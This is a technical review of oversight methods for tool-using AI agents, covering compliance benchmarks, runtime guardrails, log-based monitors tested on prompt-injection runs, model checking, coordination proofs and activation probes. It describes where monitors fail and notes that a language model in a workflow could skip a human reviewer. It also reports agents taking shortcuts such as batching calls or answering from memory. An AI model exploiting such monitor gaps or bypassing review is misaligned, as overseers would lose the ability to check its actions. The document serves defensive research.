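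Elkoussy and Perez used AgentLTL to measure how closely seven models follow a prescribed procedure. Their benchmark has twelve procedures, such as loops and branches, at five levels of difficulty, and the reference runs contain 2 to 50 calls. The tools do simple integer arithmetic and have neutral names such as tool_a, so an agent can't guess the order from the names.

A program generates the rules for each task from one reference run. They fall into six layers:

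| Layer | What it checks | Weight of each rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | the agent took the right branch and avoided the wrong one | 2.0 |
| 2 | arguments that come from the prompt | 1.5 |
| 3 | the sequence of calls as a whole | 4.0 |
| 4 | the order of pairs of calls | 3.0 |
| 5 | how often the agent called each tool | 3.0 |
| 6 | all arguments, including values from earlier results | 1.0 |

The compliance score is 1 minus the weight of the broken rules divided by the weight of all rules. Each model made 360 runs without enforcement:

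| Model | Correct answers | Sequence checks passed | Pair checks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 31.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 29.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 11.1% | 14.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro stands out. Its percentages correspond to 340 correct answers in 360 runs and, if each run had one sequence check, 55 passes. At least 285 runs must therefore have reached the correct answer but failed the check.

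The definitions in the appendix suggest why. The sequence check passes if the reference's tool names appear in the run in the reference's order, with other calls allowed in between. This is an in-order match, so it can reject a correct run that makes its calls in a different order. In the procedure with nested loops, for each number *i*, the agent calls tool_a, which returns a count, and then calls tool_b that many times. If there are two numbers and both counts are 2, the reference is a, b, b, a, b, b. An agent that makes both tool_a calls first produces a, a, b, b, b, b. It gets the same results, because these tools keep no state and neither tool_a call needs anything from tool_b, but it fails the check.

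These definitions have no special case for parallel calls. The raw record includes a step number for each call, but the trace used to check the rules keeps only the call's position in a list. When the model requests two calls together, one therefore still counts as coming before the other. Elsewhere, Elkoussy and Perez mention "step-boundary ordering" without defining it. If this means that each call must come in a later step than the one before, parallel calls would fail even when they are listed in the reference's order.

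Other figures also suggest that DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly respected the real dependencies. It passed 95.0% of the checks on call counts and 96.1% of the checks on complete arguments. Many of these arguments depend on earlier results, so an agent that called tools before it had their inputs would normally get those arguments wrong, unless it worked out the values itself.

Elkoussy and Perez instead think the models take shortcuts when following the procedure becomes burdensome, either by batching calls that should be sequential or by skipping tools and answering from memory. The prompts spell out a procedure, so a run in another order may still disobey the instructions. But the published results don't separate harmless reordering from calls made too early. Separating them would require scoring the runs against the data dependencies alone, checking only that each call comes after the calls whose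 results it uses.

A score like this also shapes behavior if developers train on it. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that was half compliance, one quarter correct answers and one quarter similarity to the reference run. Its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. The similarity term is e^(−*d*), where *d* is the number of edits between the two runs. In the cloud task, the correct run VWSAR is two edits from VSAWR, so it would score 0.14 on this term instead of 1. Such a reward would teach the agent to prefer the reference's order even where the task allows other orders.

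### Enforcing the rules during a run

Elkoussy and Perez then repeated the test with two kinds of enforcement. In block-and-warn, a program stops a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. Soft-block never lets a rule-breaking call through and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance: none | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: none | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
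| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% | 77% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% | 30% | 28% |

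Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models but also lowered the share of correct answers for five. The average share of correct answers rose by about two percentage points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Soft-block lowered the share for all seven. Under block-and-warn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 66% of sequence checks instead of 15%, but its share of correct answers fell by 23 percentage points, as one would expect if many of the blocked calls had been harmless.

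The enforcement also doesn't match the rules as defined. The sequence check can't fail during a run, because the agent could always append the whole reference sequence. Yet block-and-warn recorded 62,811 interventions for that layer and none for the pair-order check, which can fail during a run. The program that blocked the calls probably used a stricter test than the published one. The agents insisted on the blocked call after only about 1% of the sequence warnings, so the option to override a mistaken rule did little to protect them.

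Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the model is still producing its next call. If the solver rejects a call, the program discards it and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, the program can go back to the tool's name and continue from there. With a model accessed through a company's API, it has to send the whole prompt again. If the model produces no acceptable call after a set number of attempts, the program adds an error message to the conversation so the model can try something else at the next step.

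Kamath and colleagues tested this on tau-bench, a customer service simulation with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 34 tasks in which the simulated customer wants something the company's policy forbids. The comparison included agents without a guardrail, agents under DynaGuard (a language model that judges each call) and agents under AgentSpec (an earlier rule language).

| Agents | Guardrail | Runs that followed the policy |
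| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight models, average | none | 37.8% |
| | DynaGuard | 73.8% |
| | AgentSpec | 82.3% |
| | Agent-C | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 77.4% |
| | Agent-C | 100% |
| GPT-5 | none | 83.7% |
| | Agent-C | 100% |

The 100% figure follows from the design. Agent-C executes only calls that the solver accepts, and Kamath and colleagues prove that a finished run therefore satisfies the rules. The figure confirms that the program works as intended, but it can't show that the rules capture the policy.

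With Agent-C, the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Part of this gain may come from counting tasks completed by breaking the policy as failures. Still, neither model's score fell, unlike those of most models in the AgentLTL test. This may be because Agent-C's rules came from a written policy and covered only what the policy required, while AgentLTL's came from a complete reference run.

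Agent-C can also query the state of the tools, for example to check that an order belongs to the customer who is asking. This works only if nobody else changes that state between the check and the call. If a colleague deleted a server's subnet after the check but before the server started, Agent-C could accept a call that breaks Agent-C's rules.

### Rules whose earlier event is missing from the log

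A rule that one event must precede another is useful only if the log records both. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how often safety benchmarks meet this condition. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules written in a temporal logic with time limits and data. No agent ran during the study, so the results show which runs a monitor would have flagged, but not how the agents would have reacted.

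Each of the five general rules requires approval before one type of risky action: destroying data, turning off protection, moving money, sending information out, or changing a device or its settings. Most of the runs came from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo contains tasks in which outsiders try to redirect the agent through the content it reads, and STAC contains sequences of ordinary-looking calls that end in a harmful one.

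| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC, attack sequences | 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary runs of GPT-4o | 123 | 29.3% |

If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, only about 2% of the alarms would be genuine at these rates. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs to review, but not for blocking calls.

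None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs recorded an approval, and only six STAC sequences did. Without approvals, the rule "a transfer needs an earlier approval" flags every transfer, as a list of keywords would. The engine didn't cause this, since three other monitors flagged exactly the same 347 STAC sequences. Better logging wouldn't help with AgentDojo, because the user sends one message at the start and never has a chance to approve anything. In tau-bench, where the user and the agent keep talking, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before an action that changes data.

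The order of events is informative when the log contains the earlier event. One of the more specific rules flags a transfer only if the payee hasn't appeared in earlier account data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, this rule cut the share of ordinary runs flagged from 44% to 24%, and the share of successful attacks flagged from 79% to 70%. The percentages for ordinary runs come from only 25 runs, but across 700 ordinary runs from all the recorded models, the rule removed 75 false alarms.

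The log can also contain text written by outsiders, so a monitor that treats every line as fact could accept a payee it should flag. Kekatos and colleagues therefore count a payee as known only if it came back from a lookup the agent had requested. On these runs, the change caused no additional false alarms or missed attacks.

Even matching a tool's name to a type of action can go wrong. In the first version, "ack", meant to match "acknowledge", also matched "Slack", so tools with "Slack" in their names counted as approvals. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

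On AgentDojo, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each logged event so that future benchmarks can support stricter rules. The fields include the time, the tool, an approval identifier, the state before and after the action, and whether the information came from a trusted source.

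### Who writes the rules

If a partial-order plan exists, a program can produce the rules from it. The cloud plan gives five "unless" rules, one for each ordering constraint, and five "eventually" rules, one for each action. Among sequences where each action occurs once, these ten rules accept the three correct orders and no others.

Generating rules from a single run is just as easy, but the run's accidental orderings, such as A before W in VSAWR, also become rules.

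For most deployed agents, the only source is a policy written for people. Elkoussy and Perez expect experts in each field to translate it, and note that they haven't studied how well experts do this or how their mistakes affect the scores. Kamath and colleagues report that leading language models can translate policies into Agent-C's language. That saves work, but a fluent translation can still confuse Seq with Before. Someone should therefore test each rule on a few runs whose verdicts are already known. For "A before R", the three correct orders, VWSRA and a run that stops after V would expose most of the errors described above. (Exhaustive checking before deployment goes further and covers every permitted order.)

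### Stopping a run halfway

A correct alarm can still lead to a harmful response. Suppose an agent is replacing the firewall rules on a live server. It has wiped the old rules with action X and is about to add the new ones with action A. If a monitor allows only one A per run and the agent already used it during set-up, the monitor blocks the second A. The old rules are already gone, so the server is cut off from its users.

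Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run in the middle of a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Their experiments couldn't measure this because they used arithmetic tools, which leave nothing to undo. They list blocking, warning, rolling back and asking a person as possible responses, and say the right choice depends on the use.

The plan can help with that choice if someone marks in advance which sets of completed actions are safe places to stop. Stopping after V and S leaves an unused network and group, which cost little and are easy to delete. After a wipe on a running server, letting the agent finish or calling a person at once is safer than stopping. Agent-C can express a rule that A must follow every X. If the agent tries to end the run before doing A, the program records the ending as an error, but someone still has to restore the server's firewall rules.

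## Verifying every permitted order in advance

A runtime monitor catches a mistake only as the agent makes it. An overseer who has the plan before deployment can check all of its permitted orders then. The standard technique is model checking, in which a program explores every state that the system can reach and tests a rule in each one:

1. Start from the initial state and test the rule there.
2. For every action that could run in that state, work out which state it leads to.
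3. Test the rule in each new state and repeat step 2 from there, skipping any state already visited.
4. Stop when there are no new states, or when a state breaks the rule.

If a state breaks the rule, the program returns the actions that led to it as a counterexample. In the cloud task, the company rule forbids a subnet from existing alongside an unauthorised security group, and the program returns the counterexample V, W, S. For the rule that no server runs before its group is authorised, the search visits all eight completed sets and finds no violation. This proves that all three linearizations obey the rule, provided the description of the actions is accurate.

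Skipping visited states is what keeps the search small, because different orders of the same actions lead to the same completed set. The saving grows quickly if the agent sets up several servers independently:

| Servers | Completed sets | Permitted orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 64 | 2,268 |
| 3 | 512 | 20,432,412 |

For a rule about order, such as "W before S", the program also has to store the rule's status with each set. The eight sets then become eleven combinations, because three of the sets can occur with the rule either kept or broken.

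### Actions that commute

Two actions commute if neither disables the other and both orders lead to the same state. A program can often confirm this from the action descriptions alone. For actions *a* and *b*, it is enough that neither deletes a fact that the other needs or adds:

DEL(*a*) ∩ (PRE(*b*) ∪ ADD(*b*)) = ∅ and DEL(*b*) ∩ (PRE(*a*) ∪ ADD(*a*)) = ∅

W and S pass this test because both need the network and neither deletes anything. Two attempts to create a network fail the test if the account has only one free slot, because whichever comes first disables the other. The authorisation A and the wipe X can occur in either order, but they fail the test because the group ends up authorised only if A comes last.

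If a plan leaves two actions unordered, both orders can reach the goal, but the actions don't have to commute. For example, if the provider assigns addresses in order of creation, two servers may get different addresses depending on which is created first, but either assignment may satisfy the goal.

### Exploring one order in place of many

Partial order reduction uses commuting actions to shrink the search further. In each state, the program picks some of the actions that could run, called an ample set, and explores only those. The choice has to meet four conditions:

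1. The ample set is empty only if no action can run.
2. Whatever else the agent does first, it can't take an action that interferes with the ample set until it has taken an action from the set.
3. If the program leaves out any action that could run, the ample actions don't change any fact that the rule mentions.
4. If an action can run somewhere on a loop of states, the program explores it in at least one state of that loop.

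The first two conditions ensure that the smaller search still finds every dead end. The other two extend the guarantee to most rules in temporal logic.

The second condition is hard to check exactly, because it concerns everything the agent might do later. *Local State Space Analysis to Assist Partial Order Reduction* (2020) describes a stricter but easier test, which requires the ample actions to commute with all the others, including those that can't run yet. If no smaller set passes, the program explores every action, which is safe but can lose much of the possible reduction.

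The reduction is sound for the rule that no server runs before its group is authorised. After V, the agent could do W or S. These commute, and W affects only whether a subnet exists, which the rule doesn't depend on, so the program can explore W alone. After that, only one action can run at each step. The program therefore checks only VWSAR, visiting six states instead of eight. Its verdict also covers the other two orders. With three independent servers, it can check the rule for one of them by following a single order of all fifteen actions, which takes 16 states instead of 512.

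The same shortcut fails for the rule against a subnet alongside an unauthorised group. W, S and A all change facts used in this rule, so the third condition makes the program explore all of them. If the program ignored that condition and explored only S after V, and then only A, it would check only VSAWR. Because that is the one order that obeys the rule, the program would wrongly report that the rule always holds.

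Partial order reduction can miss violations of rules that count steps, even when all four conditions hold. "A comes immediately after S" is true of VWSAR and false of VSWAR, but a program that explores only W after V never checks the second order. *Structural Reductions and Stutter Sensitive Properties* (2022) therefore limits partial order reduction to stutter-insensitive rules, whose verdict stays the same if a state repeats.

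The theory of partial-order reduction is easy to get slightly wrong. In *The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction*, Neele, Valmari and Willemse (2019) found a flaw in an early correctness proof for stubborn sets, a close relative of ample sets, and gave a counterexample and a repair. Practical tools were largely unaffected because they use a more cautious approximation of the theory.

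### From a policy to a Markov chain

So far the search covers any agent that follows the plan. To find out how likely a particular agent is to break a rule, the overseer needs its policy and a model of how the environment responds. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A fixed policy chooses *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a* | *s*). Together they leave no open choices, only a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one:

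P(*s* → *s*′) = Σ_a π(*a* | *s*) · *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

Suppose that S fails one time in ten and leaves the account unchanged. After V, the policy chooses W with probability 0.6 and S with probability 0.4. Once the network and group exist, it chooses W with probability 0.25 and A with probability 0.75. The relevant part of the chain is:

| State | Next state |
| --- | --- |
| {V} | {V, W} 0.60, {V, S} 0.36, {V} again 0.04 |
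| {V, W} | {V, W, S} 0.90, {V, W} again 0.10 |
| {V, S} | {V, W, S} 0.25, {V, S, A} 0.75 |

The bad event is reaching {V, W, S}, where a subnet exists alongside an unauthorised group. It is certain from {V, W}, because the policy retries S until it works. From {V, S} it has probability 0.25. Let *x* be its probability from {V}:

*x* = 0.60 · 1 + 0.36 · 0.25 + 0.04 · *x*, so *x* = 0.69/0.96 ≈ 0.72

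If S never failed, the answer would be 0.70. Each failure gives the policy another chance to choose W.

A model checker can also compute the lowest and highest probabilities of breaking the rule over all policies that follow the plan. Here the lowest is 0, for a policy that always does S and then A, and the highest is 1, for one that always does W first. The rule therefore fails for the plan as a whole, but an agent that always takes the order VSAWR never breaks it. That result may no longer hold after developers retrain the agent or change its sampling temperature. A rule that holds for every permitted order still holds after such changes, as long as the agent follows the plan.

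Unlike a search of permitted orders, checking the policy also covers runs that depart from the plan. If the policy sometimes starts the server before authorising the group, the Markov chain includes that run.

### How large a policy the tools can check

The tool COOL-MC builds the chain for a trained network. It queries the policy for an action in the initial state, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) applies this approach to policies that choose actions at random. The method works for any network architecture as long as the policy needs only the current state.

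In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a shared budget. The full model had 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions. The Markov chain induced by the trained policy had 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and the analysis took 51 seconds. It found a 3.55% probability that a bridge fails, which the best possible policy would reduce to zero. The deterioration rates were partly invented, so the figure doesn't apply to real bridges. When Gross changed the network's input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four, the failure probability rose to 7.5%, so a verification result for a policy holds only for the inputs in the model.

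Measuring how often a policy chooses well can't replace this check, because a policy can get most individual decisions right and still fail its requirement. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two language models write the weights of small networks directly, without training. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. In one run, a round of corrections raised the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. Feedback from the model checker restored it. In a version without the fuel rule, two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed both jobs every time, because their errors were in states that didn't affect the result.

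A network that passes verification can also fail after a small change to the task. All six taxi networks built for two jobs completed them with probability 1, but when the taxi had to do a third job, two of the six had no chance of finishing. The largest model in these tests had 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

Most other tools check one decision at a time, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls step-wise verification. The tool takes a range of inputs and checks whether any makes the network choose a forbidden action. For the cloud task, the inputs could be all states in which the group is unauthorised, and the forbidden action would be R. This needs no model of the cloud provider, but the tool may flag a choice in a state the agent never reaches. It also can't determine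 whether the agent will ever finish. Even this one-step problem is NP-hard, and only three of the methods in the survey's comparison table analyse several steps.

Two other techniques ease the limits on size and on knowledge of the environment. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a 2022 method that groups states by a few facts, which someone must choose by hand, and checks the groups. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, explain how the model checker Storm, which COOL-MC uses, can work with ranges instead of exact probabilities. That would help an overseer who knows only that S fails between 5% and 15% of the time.

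### When a language model is the policy

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) built chains for five small open-weight models. For each state, their program wrote a prompt, read an action from the model's answer and added the states that action could lead to. The largest chain had 691 states and took 678 seconds. On a simple stock-trading task, one model timed out after five hours, while a reinforcement learning agent's chain of 130 states took less than a second.

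The results were exact, and most of the models did badly. On an icy grid with holes, four of the five models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for the reinforcement learning agent. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because its chain had only four states and the goal was at least six moves away. These are small models from 2025 and earlier, and current ones would probably choose better, but the method would still need at least one model call per state.

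A more basic limit is that each prompt contained only the current state, and fixed random seeds made the answers repeatable. A tool-calling agent normally sees the whole conversation. W and S commute in their effect on the cloud account, so V, W, S and V, S, W leave it in the same state, but the agent reads the results in a different order and may choose a different next action.

To merge the two histories safely, the program would need to know that the agent behaves the same way after both. For a history *h*, that means

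π(next action | *h*, W, S) = π(next action | *h*, S, W)

and the same for every later choice. Without this guarantee, it has to track histories instead of completed sets. The cloud task has 13 histories instead of eight sets, and three independent servers have more than 20 million instead of 512 sets.

A proof about the plan doesn't have this problem, because it covers every permitted choice at each step, whatever led the agent to make it. An overseer who blocks every action outside the frontier can rely on the proof even if the agent's choices depend heavily on the order of its context. That dependence only makes it harder to predict what this particular agent will do.

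#### How much the order of inputs matters

The order in which recent models see evidence can affect their answers, sometimes strongly. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models that could search for evidence. The first result page always had the same documents, and only the order of those supporting the right and wrong answers changed. This order detectably changed how often nine of the models adopted the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the effect was detectable for only one of the ten. The comparison is rough because the two conditions also differ in what evidence the model has. Still, an agent that makes tool calls gathers information piece by piece, as in the search condition, where the effect was larger.

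Other studies found order effects in different parts of the input. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, shuffled the descriptions of available tools. This barely changed performance on tasks where the tools help, but changed it considerably on the others. *The Order Effect* (2025) tested older models, such as GPT-4o mini, and found that shuffling usually lowered accuracy, with larger drops on longer inputs. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the same items in eight random orders and found that a very high proportion of test cases were sensitive to order.

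Language models' choices vary even when evidence arrives in the same order, so a fair test has to separate this variation from the effect of order. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (2026) delivers the same evidence to search agents in eight orders, with two runs per order. It subtracts the disagreement between same-order runs from that between different-order runs. If, for example, same-order runs chose a different next call 12% of the time and different-order runs 20% of the time, order would account for 8 percentage points.

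All of these studies reorder text that the model reads. None swaps two actions that the agent has already carried out, such as W and S, so they don't show how often such a swap would change a later tool call. An overseer could measure this by copying a run after V, W, S, swapping the results of W and S in the conversation, and comparing the next tool calls over many repetitions.

#### Removing the effect of order

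The simplest remedy is to put the inputs in a fixed order before the model reads them. *RoutePrism* (2026) examines memory software that clusters similar records as they arrive and keeps one from each cluster, so the order of arrival can affect which records the agent retains. Using a fixed source order for both clustering and selection removes this effect. In the cloud task, the software could always show the subnet's result before the group's. The two histories would then produce the same prompt if the identifiers, timestamps and agent's own comments also matched.

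*Set-LLM* (2025) instead changes the model, removing all information about word order and then restoring only the part that should affect the output. It includes a proof that the output stays exactly the same however the user orders a set of items. The method requires further training, so a developer who uses a closed model through an API can't apply it.

Testing takes less work than verifying every order, but it provides weaker assurance. *AgentAssay* (2026) includes tests that reorder the retrieved documents or the list of tools and require the same facts or result. Passing these tests gives evidence about the orders tested, whereas merging histories in a model checker requires the agent to behave the same way in all of them.

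### Proving coordination without proving the models

Another option is to prove only properties that don't depend on the models' answers. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) do this for teams of agents in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. A message sequence chart shows each agent as a vertical line, with the agent's steps in order from top to bottom, and each message as an arrow between two lines. The lines and arrows together give the happens-before relation for one run.

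Bollig and colleagues' language describes a whole workflow as messages, actions, branches and loops. An action can be a language model call, a tool call or a person's decision, and the proof treats it as a black box with typed inputs and outputs. One agent decides which way each branch or loop goes. A program then derives a local program for each agent by keeping the steps that involve that agent and adding messages in which the deciding agent tells the others which branch it took.

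These added messages matter because agents work at different speeds. In one example, a Planner sends a plan to a Reviewer and then to an Executor, and the Reviewer and Executor each report to an Orchestrator. If the Orchestrator took whichever message arrived first, it could take the Executor's result before the review, and the run could no longer finish as specified. The Orchestrator's derived program makes it wait for the review before taking the Executor's result.

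Bollig and colleagues prove two results, which they also checked with the proof assistant Lean 4:

- Apart from the added messages, the complete runs of the local programs are exactly the runs that the workflow describes.
- The team can't deadlock, because every partial run can continue to a complete one.

The proofs work on the structure of the workflow, so nobody has to list its states. They cover only runs that finish and assume that every loop eventually ends, so they don't cover a model call that never returns. They also don't guarantee that the computer gives every agent its turn.

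For the cloud task, a workflow could have sub-agents P and Q do W and S at the same time and report to the main agent M, which then does A and R. A would come before R in every complete run, while W and S would stay unordered. M's program would also read P's report before Q's, even if Q's arrived first.

The model decides the content of each action, so a run still matches the chart if M authorises the wrong group. A model can also influence which steps take place. In the review example, the planning step outputs whether the plan needs review, so a language model in that role could skip the human reviewer. Even when the review takes place, the Executor doesn't wait for it. An overseer who wants approval before execution has to write that order into the workflow, and the derived programs will then preserve it.

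A language model can also write the workflow while the system is running. Bollig and colleagues tested six older models on two arithmetic expressions, with ten runs per model and up to eight attempts per run. The software checked each workflow for errors in syntax and data flow before running it. It accepted a workflow in 28 of the 60 runs, and all 28 ran, but only 22 gave the right answer. GPT-4.1 passed the checks on its first attempt every time and still got four of its ten answers wrong. Under the task's rules, a division by zero made the whole result 0, but the incorrect workflows replaced only the division with 0 and returned −10.

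## Reading intended actions from a network's activations

Bollig and colleagues treat each model as a black box in their coordination proofs. An overseer with access to the model itself can also record its activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action. If the network determines the order of actions before the agent acts, the overseer may be able to read that order from the activations at that point, whereas goal recognition has to wait for the agent's behavior.

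The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. Suppose the overseer wants to know, just after V, whether a cloud agent will do W or S next. The overseer records the activations *g* at that point in many runs and labels each record with what the agent did next. Training then finds a list of weights *w* for each answer. To score an answer, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, which gives *w* · *g*. It then picks the answer with the higher score.

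A high accuracy can mislead in several ways, and each has its own control:

- If the agent does W first in 95% of runs, a probe that always answers "W" is right 95% of the time. The overseer should compare the probe with this constant guess, or use a score that gives each answer equal weight.
- The probe may work out the answer for itself. The network computes its activations from its inputs, so a powerful enough classifier could predict the next action from the inputs alone. Training the same kind of probe on the raw inputs shows how much of the work the network has already done.
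- A probe with many weights can memorise its training data. Testing it on new runs exposes this, and so does training it on shuffled labels, which should reduce its accuracy on new runs to chance.

A probe that passes all of these tests shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then check whether the agent's behavior changes to match. As a control, they make an equally large change in a random direction, because any disturbance might make the agent act differently.

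### A box-pushing game and a network that plays it

Most of the detailed evidence about order comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. In some levels, the agent can move the boxes onto the targets in several orders. In others, a box pushed too early blocks the way for the next one, which constrains the order even though no explicit rule specifies it.

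The network in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory persists from step to step and is arranged in layers with the same layout as the board. In the main version, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Before each action, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. Its designers gave it no model of the game's rules and no search procedure, and it learns from reward alone. Yet it solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move, as one would expect from an agent that plans.

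### A map of moves without a timetable

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They trained a DRC that solves 97.3% of unseen levels and probed its memory for two facts about each square:

- **Agent approach direction**: the direction in which the agent will next move onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction**: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

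The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can assign them until the level is over. The probes were trained on 3,000 levels and tested on 1,000 new ones. Some probes used the activations for a single square, and others used those for a 3-by-3 block of squares.

The agent never touches most squares again, so a probe could be highly accurate even if its output were always "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five possible outputs. The figures below are averages of the scores they published for each output.

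| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Same probe on the raw board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent direction, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent direction, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box direction, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box direction, 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The single-square comparison puts the raw-board probe at a disadvantage, because one square of the board shows only whether it contains a wall, a box, a target or the agent, which can hardly reveal a direction. The 3 × 3 comparison is fairer, and the gap is still more than 0.4.

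The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes develop gradually. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the arrows matched the agent's later moves better with time. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some levels, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor that turned out to be unusable, then switched to a longer route. In others, they first led two boxes to the same target, then led one of them to a different target.

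This map omits much of the order in which the agent intends to push the boxes. The arrows fix the order of pushes along one box's route, because the box has to leave each square before it can leave the next, but they don't show which box moves first. The map therefore resembles a partial-order plan with a separate chain of pushes for each box. If four boxes each need three pushes, the chains can interleave in 369,600 ways, although walls, blocked paths and walking distance rule out most of them. The map shows the order of two boxes only where their routes leave the same square in different directions, since the label records whichever push comes next.

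Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent represents when it will take each action. They trained separate probes on an entire layer to predict the action at each step from one to ten steps ahead. Each probe had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a single-square probe, but predicted actions only modestly better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw board. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't plan by representing a sequence of actions, although their result rules out only a sequence that a linear probe can read.

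### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the map drives behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own path and 200 to test the path of a box.

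| Intervention | Layer | Probe's weights | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes diverted the agent surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely from one set of random weights to the next. The layer 1 result for boxes is therefore weak evidence, while the layer 3 result is strong evidence. Both interventions change where the agent or a box goes, but neither makes the agent push one box before another.

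### Which box comes next

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained similar probes on another DRC and tested them on much harder levels. Their box-direction probe predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. But they point out that this falls short of a complete plan, because the agent also has to know the order in which to move the boxes. So they trained two more probes, one to identify the next box the agent would move and one to identify the next target it would fill.

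They also used a more precise intervention. If the probe's score for an answer is below a chosen level α, they make the smallest change to the activations *h* that raises it to α:

*h*′ = *h* + *w* · max(0, α − *w* · *h*) / ‖*w*‖²

The causal effect is the share of cases in which the agent then acts in the way the edit was meant to produce. The best-case figure for the direction probes comes from trying all the alternative directions and counting a success if any of them works without an obvious dead end, such as a box stuck against a wall.

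| Probe | F1 | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

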